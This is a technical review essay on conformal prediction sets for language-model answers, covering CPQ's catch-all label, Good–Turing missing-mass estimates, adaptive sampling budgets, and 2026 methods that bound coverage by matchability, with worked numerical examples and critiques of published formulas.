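| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| C, D, E | 0.1 each | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Label | none | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With Good's formula, a threshold of 0.95 would return C, D and E and leave out A, the most frequent answer. The scaled shares put the answers in a sensible order.

To calibrate, CPQ draws answers to each calibration question and groups them into clusters. The question's score is that of the correct answer if one was drawn, and that of the catch-all label otherwise. The threshold is the score at the usual rank. Su and colleagues had given an infinite score to every question without a correct sample. CPQ gives such a question a score between 1 and 2, which is lower when the sample contains more singletons.

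How answers are grouped changes the number of singletons, which affects the label. Noorani and colleagues ask an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whether each of two answers entails the other. They merge the two if one answer entails the other and the reverse is not a contradiction. "1 October 1998" therefore joins "1998", because the full date entails the year, and this removes some false singletons. However, an answer needs to match only one member of a cluster, so "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998" could share a cluster if "1998" is already in it.

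### Why a poor estimate cannot break the guarantee

For each question, exactly one candidate represents the correct answer, either its cluster or the catch-all label. CPQ computes that candidate's score the same way for calibration questions and new ones, using only the question, its correct answer and its sample. If the questions are exchangeable, their scores are too, so by the usual argument for split conformal prediction, the new question's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it is, the set contains the candidate that represents the correct answer, so augmented coverage is at least 1 − α.

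The proof does not require the number of singletons divided by the number of draws to estimate the missing mass. The guarantee would still hold if a random number between 0 and 1 replaced this estimate, or if the model's answers had little to do with the truth. The proof does require the rule for drawing answers to be fixed before calibration, so Noorani and colleagues tune that rule on a separate set of questions.

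The guarantee also depends on how the researcher judges correctness. Noorani and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. If the model gives the right answer in different words, the question counts as a sampling failure. The guarantee still holds for this strict definition of correctness, but the extra failures can raise the catch-all rate.

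The quality of the estimate affects only which questions get the label, and that depends only on how the estimates rank the questions. A uniform bias in the Good–Turing estimate is harmless because calibration adjusts the threshold to match. If every estimate were doubled or raised by 0.05, the same questions would still get the label. Scatter in the estimates is a problem because it changes the ranking, and with ten draws the scatter is large.

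### An example with 99 calibration questions

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If 90 or more questions have a correct sample, their scores are all at most 1, so the threshold is too. The label then enters a set only in the rare case where the threshold is exactly 1 and all the draws for a new question differ, which gives the label a score of 1 as well.

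Suppose 95 of the 99 calibration questions have a correct sample and no scores tie. The threshold leaves nine questions uncovered, four because no sample was correct and five because the correct sample's score was too high. No new question gets the catch-all label, even if all its sampled answers differ. The four sampling failures fit within the 10% miss rate that the user accepts, so CPQ does not flag them.

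If only 70 questions have a correct sample, the other 29 are failures, all with scores of 1 or more. The 90th lowest score overall is the 20th lowest among the failures. Because a higher estimate means a lower score, it belongs to the failure with the 20th largest missing-mass estimate. If that estimate is 0.2, the threshold is 1.8. Each new set keeps all its sampled answers, plus the label if the question's estimate is 0.2 or higher, which requires at least two singletons in ten draws.

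Some questions with a correct sample also have two or more singletons. If 21 of the 70 do, and exactly 20 of the failures have an estimate of 0.2 or higher, the calibration questions divide as follows.

| | Label in the set | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample contains the correct answer | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Sample omits the correct answer | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Total | 41 | 58 | 99 |

The sets cover 90 of the 99 questions, 70 with a correct answer and 20 only through the label. The catch-all rate is 41%. If a better estimate had ranked all 29 failures above the other questions, 20 labels would have been enough to cover the same number of questions. If ten of the failures had no singletons, the 20th largest estimate among the failures would have been 0, and every set would have included the label.

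### Whether the sampled answers stay in the set

Under the printed rule, a set that includes the label also contains every sampled answer. In the first version of the paper, however, Noorani and colleagues write that CPQ removes the other answers when it has to include the label, because the label already accounts for the rest of the possible answers. That reasoning does not fit their definition of the label, which covers only answers outside the sample. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 omits the passage but prints the same rule.

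The reported set sizes suggest that the experiments did remove answers. If the draws stay the same, raising the coverage target under the printed rule can only add answers to a set. But in a test of GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, the average number of sampled answers in a set fell from 3.47 to 1.70 as the target rose from 60% to 80%, while the catch-all rate rose from 4% to 40%.

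Removing the answers changes what coverage means. In the example, 21 of the 41 sets with the label also contain a correct answer. If CPQ reduced all 41 to the label alone, 49 sets would contain the correct answer, and the label would correctly stand for a missing answer in 20 more. Augmented coverage would fall from 90 of the 99 questions to 69, or about 70%, and the guarantee would fail. The guarantee holds only if the label means "any answer at all". In their tests, Noorani and colleagues count every set with the label as covered, which fits this broader meaning.

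The broader meaning would hardly change which questions get the label. With a very large λ, the aim is still to use as few labels as possible, so they go to the questions whose sample is most likely to omit the correct answer. But keeping the answers seems clearly better for the user, because "A, B, C or something else" rules out no more than "something" does, yet gives three answers to check.

### What the label tells a user

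As Azizi notes, the label enlarges the space of possible outputs without raising the rate of correct answers. In the example, 70 of the 99 samples contain a correct answer, with or without labels. A method that put the label in every set and kept all the samples would have an augmented coverage of 100%. Azizi therefore recommends reporting ordinary coverage, augmented coverage and the catch-all rate together. For the example, they are 71%, 91% and 41%.

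Noorani and colleagues would reply that an explicit warning is better than a false guarantee. If the model never produced the correct answer, they argue, the only honest option is to admit that the answer could be anything. This is a strong argument against methods that discard sampling failures before calibration. With a failure rate of 30%, the stated coverage of such a method can be 90% when its actual coverage is 63%. CPQ's sets contain the correct answer for 70% of the same questions, and the label covers another 20%, so a user who knows what the label means is not misled about the total.

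The label warns only that the correct answer may not be among the sampled answers. In the example, the sample contains the correct answer in 21 of the 41 sets with the label. The absence of the label doesn't guarantee that the set contains the correct answer. Every miss occurs in a set without the label, because a set with the label and all the sampled answers covers every possible answer. In the example, nine of the 58 sets without the label (16%) lack the correct answer, although the user accepted 10%.

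If the sampling-failure rate f is above α, the share of sets without the label that miss the correct answer is α divided by the share of all sets that lack the label. The table compares a perfect estimate, which ranks every failure ahead of every other question, with a useless one, which is unrelated to failure. The figures assume an error level of 10% and ignore ties and sampling variation.

| Sampling-failure rate | Catch-all rate, perfect estimate | Misses among sets without the label | Catch-all rate, useless estimate | Misses among sets without the label |
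|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10.5% | 33% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 12.5% | 67% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 16.7% | 80% | 50% |

If the estimate is useless, a set without the label is as likely to lack the correct answer as any sample was before calibration. Augmented coverage is 90% in every row, so it alone cannot show whether the label is informative.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier method that lets a model decline to answer. That method limits the probability that the model answers and is wrong. But users can see whether the model has answered, so they need to know how often it is right when it does. The corresponding figure for CPQ is the share of sets without the label that contain the correct answer. CPQ's guarantee puts no useful limit on this share when the label is common.

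The label's value therefore depends on how it is used. If it prompts someone to look up the answer or ask a stronger model, the 21 unnecessary labels in the example lead to 21 needless checks, while the 20 justified ones catch about two thirds of the failures. If the system withholds its answers whenever the label appears, it also withholds 21 correct ones. Azizi warns that users may trust sets too readily if they believe the stated coverage applies without conditions, and that frequent refusals can keep useful information from them.

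### The same problem with unseen classes

A similar problem arises in *open-set* classification, where the correct label may not occur in the data. For example, a face-recognition system with a collection of named photographs may be given a new photograph of somebody who is not in the collection. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard conformal sets can fall short of their target coverage in this setting, because they can contain only labels that occur in the data. If half of all new photographs show people outside the collection, coverage cannot exceed 50%, whatever the target.

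Their solution also adds a "joker" that stands for all unseen classes. A short conference paper, *Conformal Classification with New Labels* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2025), introduced the method as Conformal Good–Turing Classification. Ngnie (2026), in *CP-POL + PPI*, likewise combines conformal sets over the observed classes with a calibrated test for new ones.

Xie and colleagues include the joker unless a test gives enough evidence that the new photograph shows a known person. Suppose the collection has n photographs, and M of the people in it appear exactly once. If the new photograph shows a stranger, the n + 1 photographs together contain M + 1 singletons, and the new one is among them. All orderings are equally likely, so the chance that the last photograph is a singleton equals the share of singletons among the n + 1. It follows that, for any number u, the probability that the person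 is a stranger and

(M + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ u

is at most u. This ratio is the Good–Turing estimate with the new photograph counted as one more singleton. If the method leaves out the joker only when the ratio is at most 0.05, it wrongly leaves it out for at most 5% of new photographs.

The rest of the permitted error goes to an ordinary conformal set over the known names. With α = 0.1, for example, the method could allow a 5% chance that the person is a stranger and the set leaves out the joker, and a 5% chance that the person is known and the set omits their name. The two errors add up to at most 10%, so the guarantee holds for any number of possible classes. A third share can go to a second test, which lets the method return only the joker when there is strong evidence that the person is a stranger.

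The plain ratio is the same for every new photograph, so the joker enters either all the sets or none. Xie and colleagues therefore train a program to score how closely each photograph resembles those of people who appear at least twice. The test counts only the singletons that score at least as high as the new photograph. With 99 photographs and 20 singletons, the plain ratio is 21/100 = 0.21, too high to leave out the joker at a limit of 0.05. If only three of the 20 singletons score at least as high as the new photograph, the ratio falls to 4/100 = 0.04, and the method leaves out the joker.

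In simulations, this version included the joker much less often than the version that ignored the features of the data. Xie and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities with a coverage target of 80%. When the collection was small, the new method met the target but the standard method did not, because many of the people in new photographs were missing from the collection. The version that performed best uses the data to decide how to split the permitted error, and its guarantee is proved only for large samples or supported only by experiments.

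The two methods penalize the extra element differently. CPQ penalizes every use of the catch-all label and will keep any number of sampled answers to avoid it. Xie and colleagues penalize the joker only when the correct class was already in the data, and they let the user weigh this penalty against the size of the set. They also set the error for the joker separately from the error for known names, so their method can drop unlikely names and still include the joker, which CPQ's printed rule cannot do.

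A more important difference is the source of the sample. In the photograph collection, the known names and the new name come from the same population, so the number of singletons is direct evidence about whether the new name is missing. In CPQ, the model generates the sample, but the correct answer is independent of the model. Singletons there are evidence about whether the model's next answer would be new, which is a different event from the correct answer being missing.

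The photograph test could therefore fail badly on a model's answers. Qwen3-8B's 50 answers about the Museum of Bags and Purses contain no singletons, so the ratio is 1/51, or about 0.02. With a limit of 0.05, the test would leave out the joker, even though the correct answer is not among the 50. CPQ's guarantee avoids this error because it relies on the exchangeability of questions rather than answers. CPQ uses the calibration questions to estimate how often samples like this one omit the correct answer.

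The proof of CPQ's guarantee also allows the kind of improvement that helped with photographs. Any score computed the same way for every question can replace the Good–Turing estimate, as long as any training uses separate questions. The score could use the question's wording or a second model's answers, for example. The guarantee stays the same, and the catch-all rate falls if the new score ranks the failures better.

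## 2025: deciding how many answers to sample, and the first test results

CPQ can use the catch-all label less often if the label is scored better or if sampling finds the correct answer more often. The other half of CPQ is meant to improve the sampling without increasing the total number of draws. The user sets an average sampling budget B, such as 20 answers per question, and CPQ draws more answers for some questions than for others.

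Noorani and colleagues derive the division of draws by assuming, as for the label's score, that the model's probabilities are the true ones. They choose the number of draws for each question to minimise the expected missing mass, averaged over questions, while keeping the average number of draws at or below B. Only then do they choose the rule for building sets, and they acknowledge that this two-step approach only approximates the best joint solution.

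### Each draw helps less than the one before

A draw lowers the missing mass only if it produces an answer that has not yet appeared. An answer with probability p is still unseen after t draws with probability (1 − p)^t. The next draw produces it with probability p, and the missing mass then falls by p. Summed over all answers, the expected drop from the next draw is

Σ p²(1 − p)^t.

Each further draw multiplies every term by 1 − p, so the expected drop shrinks. A single lucky draw can still lower the missing mass a lot.

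The table shows the formula's results for three questions. On the first, the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and ten others with probability 0.01 each. The second has the distribution from the earlier examples, with three answers at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and twenty at 0.01 each. On the third, the model has 1,000 equally likely answers.

| Draws so far | Concentrated: missing mass | Expected drop from next draw | Worked example: missing mass | Expected drop from next draw | Scattered: missing mass | Expected drop from next draw |
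|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.082 | 0.698 | 0.168 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.330 | 0.029 | 0.995 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.238 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.082 | 0.001 | 0.178 | 0.003 | 0.980 | 0.001 |

After ten draws on each question, an extra draw helps most on the worked example. The scattered question has by far the largest missing mass, but another draw barely reduces it.

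### Moving a draw to where it helps more

Suppose the concentrated question and the worked example each get ten draws. Moving one draw from the concentrated question to the worked example raises the concentrated question's expected missing mass by about 0.001 and lowers the worked example's by 0.010. Their combined expected missing mass falls by about 0.009, with no extra draws.

Moving draws from the concentrated question to the worked example keeps lowering the average missing mass until the concentrated question has three draws and the worked example has 17. Moving one more would raise the concentrated question's missing mass by 0.009 and lower the worked example's by only 0.004. Moving one back would lower the concentrated question's by 0.002 but raise the worked example's by 0.005. The average missing mass over the two questions has fallen from 0.164 to 0.144. If the scattered question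 were added and the total rose to 30 draws, the best division would give the scattered question none.

When moving draws between questions can't lower the average missing mass any further, a single cut-off separates the draws worth making from the rest across all questions. Noorani and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If the best division of draws broke this rule, one group of questions would have last draws worth less than some value, and another group would have next draws worth more. Moving one draw per question from part of the first group to an equal-sized part of the second would stay within the budget and lower the average missing mass, so the division could not have been the best. The theorem assumes that no single question has a positive probability of being asked, which guarantees that equal-sized parts exist.

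The resulting rule is to keep drawing answers to a question until the next draw is expected to lower its missing mass by less than the cut-off. CPQ finds the cut-off on a separate part of the calibration questions by trying a grid of values until the average number of draws fits the budget. This doesn't guarantee the same average on new questions.

The published formula for the rule has its inequality reversed. Noorani and colleagues write the change in missing mass, Δ, and the cut-off, β*, as negative numbers. Their theorem and their explanation in words both imply stopping when Δ rises above β*, towards zero. But the formula printed in both the June 2025 and NeurIPS versions stops when the estimate of Δ is at or below β*, which is when another draw would help a lot. This leaves some doubt about which rule the experiments used.

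*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) describes an older method for dividing draws among several random sources, meant to find as many dangerous failure scenarios in a power grid as possible. For each source, it adds the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass to a bonus that is larger for sources with few draws so far, and it takes the next draw from the source with the highest total. This makes sense when every new discovery counts equally, because the missing mass is the chance of making one, but for CPQ a new answer counts only in proportion to its probability. The older method would take most of its draws from the scattered question, where nearly every draw gives a new answer.

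### Estimating the drop from doubletons

The probabilities p are unknown, so CPQ has to estimate the expected drop from the sample. The derivation resembles that of the Good–Turing estimate, with doubletons in place of singletons. In t + 2 draws, an answer of probability p occurs exactly twice with probability

C(t + 2, 2) × p²(1 − p)^t,

where C(t + 2, 2) = (t + 2)(t + 1)/2. Adding this up over all answers gives the expected number of doubletons, so

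Σ p²(1 − p)^t = 2 × (expected doubletons in t + 2 draws) / ((t + 2)(t + 1)).

Noorani and colleagues replace the expected number by N₂, the number of doubletons in the t draws already made, and simplify the denominator to t². The estimated change in missing mass is then

−2N₂/t².

In the ten-draw sample, B is the only doubleton, so the estimate is −2/100 = −0.02. The simplification matters at this sample size. Without it, the denominator would be 12 × 11 = 132 and the estimate would be −0.015.

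The estimator that Noorani and colleagues call novel has a precedent. In *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage* (1956), Good and Toulmin gave a series for the share of a population that an enlarged sample would cover. For one additional draw, the first term of the predicted gain is 2N₂/t². They had a similar use in mind, helping entomologists and language teachers decide "whether it is worth enlarging our sample". Noorani and colleagues' contribution is to use the quantity to divide draws among questions put to a language model.

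They tested the estimate on two artificial distributions, one with 100 equally likely answers and one in which each probability is 5% lower than the one before. Over 100 trials, the estimate followed the true drop closely and varied much less than the obvious alternative of subtracting successive Good–Turing estimates. The ten-draw sample shows why subtraction is erratic. Its Good–Turing estimate is 0.30, and an eleventh draw changes it to 0.27 if the draw is A, 0.18 if it is C and 0.36 if it is a new answer. These changes are far larger than the expected drop of 0.01.

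Both are flatter than language model distributions often are, like the distributions in Lee and Böhme's test. In the worked distribution, the estimate after ten draws averages 0.012 in size, reasonably close to the true 0.010. But a sample of ten can only give estimates of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and about half of all samples give 0 because they have no doubletons.

The estimate also describes an average over possible samples, but the decision to stop concerns one particular sample. If the ten-draw sample missed 18 answers with probability 0.01 each, the next draw has an 18% chance of lowering the missing mass by 0.01, an expected drop of 0.0018. If it missed a single answer whose probability is 0.18, the expected drop is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032. The estimate is 0.02 in both cases.

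### When the estimate is zero

Two very different samples both have no doubletons: one in which all ten answers agree, and one in which all ten differ.

| Ten draws | Singletons | Doubletons | Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass | Estimated drop from the next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A five times, B twice, C, D and E once | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Five answers, twice each | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
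| All different | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If CPQ follows the rule as intended in its theorem, it stops sampling in both cases. When all ten answers agree, stopping avoids draws that would probably repeat the same answer. When all ten differ, CPQ stops even though the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is at its highest. That high estimate also makes the question a strong candidate for the catch-all label.

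This isn't sensible, because ten different answers don't show that the model's answers are too scattered for more sampling to help. With 65 equally likely answers, ten draws all differ about 48% of the time. Twenty more draws would then lower the expected missing mass from 0.86 to 0.63, a larger drop than they would give on most questions.

The row with five pairs is contradictory because the next draw can't remove more missing mass than there is. CPQ would keep sampling this question even though it estimates the missing mass to be zero.

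The estimated drop can also be zero by chance. If an eleventh draw is added to the ten-draw sample and it is B, then B has occurred three times and no doubletons are left, so the estimate is zero and CPQ stops. If the draw is C, there are two doubletons, and the estimate rises to 0.033. CPQ checks the estimate after every draw and stops the first time the estimate is low, so it tends to stop when the estimate happens to be too low.

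The problem is worst at the beginning. One draw can't contain a doubleton, so the intended rule would stop every question after its first answer unless the user sets a minimum number of draws. Neither version of the paper states one. The printed inequality instead stops after two identical answers and never stops while all the answers differ. Noorani and colleagues list noisy estimates from very few draws as a limitation, but report that the estimates are stable in practice with modest budgets.

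Mistakes in grouping answers add to the noise. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) describe CPQ's policy as a stopping rule based on missing probabilities. They warn that such rules can be fragile when errors create many spurious rare categories, as happens in DNA sequencing. In the ten-draw sample, separating the two wordings of B removes the only doubleton and stops the sampling. Splitting two of the five wordings of A into their own cluster adds a doubleton, which doubles the estimated drop and prolongs the sampling.

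*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) avoids some of these problems by first giving every question a small fixed number of draws. Most of the remaining draws go to questions whose first answers disagree, so ten different answers lead to more sampling instead of ending it. On five reasoning benchmarks and five models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, this raised the accuracy of the most common answer by 2.3% on average compared with dividing the draws equally. The test did not involve prediction sets, where the aim is for the correct answer to appear at least once.

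The ideal signal for that aim would be q, the probability that one draw is correct. The chance that the first t draws are all wrong and the next is correct is q(1 − q)^t. For t = 10, this is 0.0005 when q = 0.5, 0.035 when q = 0.09 and 0.001 when q = 0.001. Bae (2026) likewise notes in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* that an extra attempt is worth most on questions of intermediate difficulty. Doubletons reflect q only if the model's moderately likely answers include the correct one. If a model's draws are split among several wrong answers, CPQ can use many draws on the question without improving the chance of including the correct answer.

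Other questions might give a more reliable estimate of the value of another draw than a handful of answers to the same question. In *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*, Zheng and Zhu (2026) vary the number of draws per input while keeping the average fixed, for tasks with continuous outputs such as the path of a taxi. They draw many samples for each of a separate set of inputs, measure how much each extra draw helps, and train a program to predict this for new inputs before any sampling. With an average of five draws, the prediction sets for taxi paths in Porto covered about 37% less area than with five draws for every input. Nobody has shown that the gain would be as large for text.

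### How much each half of CPQ contributes

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on three main tasks, after removing any answer options so that the models had to reply in free text.

| Task | Questions | Model | Average draws in the component test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the shape drawn by a list of graphics commands | 250 | Llama 3 8B | 30 |
| Work out a date from a description | 250 | Llama 3 8B | 20 |
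| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 300 | Mixtral 8x7B | 7 |

They randomly split each set of questions, half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 50 such splits. They scored answers by the strict exact-match rule described earlier. Because the 50 splits reuse the same 250 or 300 questions, the spread they report is a poor measure of how much results would vary with new questions.

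The component test compared three versions. The simplest drew the same number of answers for every question and used one cut-off to decide both whether to include the label and how many answers to keep. The second used the doubleton rule to divide the draws among questions but kept the single cut-off. Full CPQ also used the scores for answers and label described earlier. On all three tasks, full CPQ had the lowest catch-all rate, and its sets contained more sampled answers. In tests with other budgets, uneven sampling helped most when draws were scarce. With a large budget, most of the correct answers the model could give turned up anyway.

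The NeurIPS version gives exact figures for the GPT-4o test on SimpleQA mentioned earlier.

| Coverage target | Catch-all rate: equal draws, simple calibration | Catch-all rate: uneven draws, simple calibration | Catch-all rate: full CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 11% | 4% |
| 65% | 19% | 16% | 11% |
| 70% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| 80% | 48% | 41% | 40% |

Uneven sampling lowered the catch-all rate by one to seven percentage points. But at the 60%, 65% and 80% targets, it also lowered measured coverage by two or three points, and covering fewer questions takes fewer labels. At the 70% target, where coverage was unchanged, the rate fell by only one point. The new scores reduced the rate by a further one to seven points but made the lists of sampled answers longer. At the 60% target, the average number of sampled answers in a set rose from 0.85 with the simplest version to 3.47 with full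 CPQ.

These figures are weak evidence for the sampling policy. Azizi later tested CPQ's scores with a fixed 50 answers per question instead of using the policy, so those results don't add to the evidence for it.

Noorani and colleagues also compared four methods of grouping answers, using Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. The catch-all rate was between 42% and 44% at an 80% target and between 8% and 10% at a 60% target. The choice of method therefore had little effect on the average rate, although it may still have changed which questions received the catch-all label.

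### Comparison with the earlier methods

The other comparison was with Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen, which calibrate when to stop drawing and which answers to discard. Neither has a catch-all label, so Noorani and colleagues added one to the methods' possible outputs and left the procedures otherwise unchanged. Neither method lets the user fix the number of draws, so they measured how many each used and adjusted CPQ's cut-off to match. When the two methods' numbers differed in the additional comparisons, CPQ got the smaller one.

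The table gives the catch-all rate for each method, with measured augmented coverage in brackets.

| Task and target | CPQ | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 80% | 0.00 (0.79) | 0.48 (0.83) | 0.00 (0.84) |
| GSM8K, 90% | 0.00 (0.89) | 0.54 (0.89) | 0.10 (0.86) |
| GSM8K, 95% | 0.16 (0.95) | 0.70 (0.93) | 0.61 (0.93) |
| GSM8K, 97% | 0.48 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.93) | 0.56 (0.93) |
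| Shapes, 60% | 0.07 (0.61) | 0.40 (0.58) | 0.38 (0.68) |
| Shapes, 80% | 0.52 (0.81) | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.76 (0.85) |
| Shapes, 90% | 0.76 (0.90) | 0.77 (0.88) | 0.93 (0.95) |
| Dates, 70% | 0.25 (0.71) | 0.32 (0.68) | 0.51 (0.78) |
| Dates, 80% | 0.47 (0.81) | 0.41 (0.72) | 0.71 (0.88) |
| Dates, 90% | 0.72 (0.90) | 0.63 (0.84) | 0.92 (0.96) |

CPQ's coverage was always within about one point of the target, as expected from its guarantee. Its catch-all rate was usually the lowest, sometimes by a wide margin. Conformal Language Modeling had a lower rate on the date questions at the 80% and 90% targets, but its coverage fell well short of both. At the 80% target it covered 0.72, close to the 0.71 that CPQ reached at the 70% target with a catch-all rate of only 0.25. The catch-all rates also exaggerate CPQ's lead over SCOPE-Gen on shapes and dates, because SCOPE-Gen covered more questions than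 the target required.

The adapted version of Conformal Language Modeling may not represent the original fairly. Its average coverage fell below the target in 13 of the 15 comparisons that Noorani and colleagues report, while the original's never did in Quach and colleagues' own tests. Either the added label or the small calibration sets seem to have weakened the method.

Some of CPQ's advantage also doesn't require estimating missing mass. On GSM8K, CPQ's coverage was within a point of the 80% target without labels. A rule that returned every sampled answer would have covered at least as many questions, also without labels. Conformal Language Modeling put the label in 48% of its sets, so most of the gap between it and CPQ must come from how the adapted method uses the label and discards answers. The comparison tables leave out set sizes, so they don't show how many more answers a user of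 CPQ would have to check.

A rough calculation suggests that the Good–Turing estimates saved few labels at high targets. On the date questions, CPQ covered 61% of questions at the 60% target with the label in 6% of sets. The sample must therefore have contained the correct answer for at least 55% of questions, which puts the sampling-failure rate at 45% or less. With a failure rate of 45%, a method that keeps every sampled answer and attaches labels at random needs the label in

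1 − 0.10/0.45 = 78%

of its sets to reach 90% coverage. CPQ needed it in 72%. The same calculation for shapes also gives 78% for random labels, against 76% for CPQ. If CPQ drew more answers at the 90% target than at the 60% target, failures were rarer there, and random labels would have done even better than 78%. At the 80% target, the random rates are at most 56% for dates and 57% for shapes, compared with 47% and 52% for CPQ.

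All these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024 (Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o), and GSM8K dates from 2021. The numbers therefore don't describe how often current models would need the label, even on the same questions.

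## 2026: the ceiling on coverage when only sampled answers may be listed

CPQ reaches its coverage target by using a label to stand in for missing answers. Several papers from 2026 leave the label out, so their sets contain only answers that the model gave. These papers show how much coverage such sets can reach, even if it is less than the user wanted.

### Coverage cannot exceed matchability

Matchability is the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples. If a method may list only sampled answers and its set for a question contains a correct answer, that answer must be among the samples. Every covered question is therefore a question with a correct sample, so

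coverage ≤ matchability.

The proof doesn't depend on the score, the calibration questions, the error level or exchangeability. An expert who recognised the correct answer whenever it was sampled could reach the ceiling with one answer per set, but could not exceed it.

Conformal theorems guarantee the coverage a user asks for only if the most permissive output a method can return meets the target on every question. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for guarantees on generated outputs, states this condition explicitly. For prediction sets, it means that the longest possible set must always contain a correct answer. A method that lists only sampled answers breaks the condition whenever none of the samples is correct. *Conf-Gen* suggests restoring it with an "Abstain" element that counts as a success, which serves the same purpose as CPQ's label. Without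 such an element, the user has to choose a target that the samples can reach.

### The lowest error level that the samples allow

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this limit on coverage from the calibration questions. If F of n calibration questions have no correct answer among their samples, it puts the minimum achievable risk at F/(n + 1). With 99 questions and 20 such failures, the minimum risk is 20/100 = 0.20, which would allow coverage of up to 80%.

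Their method then looks for the strictest threshold on the answers' scores that satisfies

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

A miss here is any calibration question whose set lacks a correct answer, either because none was sampled or because the threshold removed it. The added 1 allows for the new question also being a miss. In the example, 20 questions are misses even when the sets keep every sampled answer, so the left side is never below 21/100. The method can therefore find a threshold only when α ≥ 0.21, not at the supposed minimum of 0.20.

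The two numbers differ because the formula for the minimum lacks the added 1. Li, Hu and colleagues write that they replace the unknown loss on the new question with its upper limit of 1, but their formula in effect sets it to 0. The result is slightly below the observed failure rate, 20/99 = 0.202. With the 2,000 calibration questions they used for each dataset, the two numbers differ by only 0.0005.

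*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and gives each failed calibration question an infinite score, as Su and colleagues did in 2024. In the example, its threshold also becomes finite only at α = 0.21. The scores are computed partly from the model's internal layers, which may shorten the sets but cannot lower this minimum α.

Above α = 0.21, each additional percentage point allows the threshold to remove the correct answer from one more question. At α = 0.25, the rule allows 24 misses. Twenty of them are sampling failures, so the threshold may remove the correct answer from four more questions.

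A more serious difficulty is that the minimum is only an estimate, and Li, Hu and colleagues state their guarantee for any α at or above it. Suppose the true rate at which sampling fails is 12% of questions and the user wants α = 0.10. About 24% of calibration sets with 99 questions would contain nine or fewer failures, few enough for the rule to accept. A user with one of these sets would expect 90% coverage, although no list of sampled answers can cover more than 88%. The usual guarantee averages over all calibration sets, but this user proceeds only with those that contain nine or fewer failures. With 2,000 calibration questions, the chance of wrongly accepting α = 0.10 falls to about 0.2%.

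Li, Hu and colleagues tested the method on six datasets covering conversation, trivia, science, medicine and finance. They used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, drew 20 answers per question, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Coverage typically fell short of the target when the allowed error rate was below the estimated minimum, and stayed close to or above the target otherwise. The shortfall was unavoidable because no threshold can raise coverage above the ceiling, so the results at or above the minimum are better evidence that the method works. Changing the score changed the size of the sets but left coverage broadly the same.

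### High-confidence limits and averages

Conformal Language Modeling limits the probability of an unlucky calibration set to δ. SAFER, a later method that Hu, Wang and colleagues describe in *MiRD* (2026), similarly puts a high-confidence upper limit on the sampling-failure rate for a given number of draws, then filters the sampled answers. For 20 failures among 99 questions, the standard Clopper–Pearson limit at 95% confidence is about 0.28, while the cruder Hoeffding limit is 0.325.

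Hu and colleagues use the lower figure (F + 1)/(n + 1), or 0.21. Its average over calibration sets is at least as high as the true failure rate, but the figure from a single set can be too low. If the true rate is 20%, the figure falls below 20% for about 38% of calibration sets with 99 questions, whereas the Clopper–Pearson limit is too low for at most 5% of sets.

Hu and colleagues present the lower figure as an advantage, and it is one for somebody who recalibrates often. A hospital that calibrates once and relies on the result for a year has more reason to want the 0.28. The choice matters less with more data. With 4,000 calibration questions and a failure rate of 20%, the two figures are about 20% and 21%.

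### Splitting the misses in two

MiRD, short for Miscoverage Risk Decomposition, treats sampling failures and wrongful removals as separate risks. If f is the sampling-failure rate and s is the share of the remaining questions from which the method removes every correct answer, then

total miss rate = f + (1 − f)s.

MiRD estimates f by the average method and sets a threshold intended to keep s at or below α, so α limits only the removals. The simplest bound on the total is f + α, or 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.31 in the example. The exact decomposition gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28 if the failure rate is 0.20, or 0.289 with the estimate of 0.21. The simple sum is higher because it also applies α to samples that contain no correct answer to remove.

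MiRD sets its threshold using the correct answer's score for all 99 calibration questions, including the 20 failures. It assumes that these scores and the new question's score are exchangeable, given that the new question's sample contains a correct answer. This can't be true for the scores Hu and colleagues use, which are one minus an answer's share of the draws. An answer that was never drawn scores 1, so 20 of the 99 calibration scores are 1, but the new question's score must be below 1 because its correct answer was drawn at least once.

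Hu and colleagues explain in an appendix that the error is conservative, because extra scores of 1 can only raise the threshold. MiRD's sets therefore contain everything that sets calibrated on the 79 successful questions would contain, and those sets include a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α when one was sampled.

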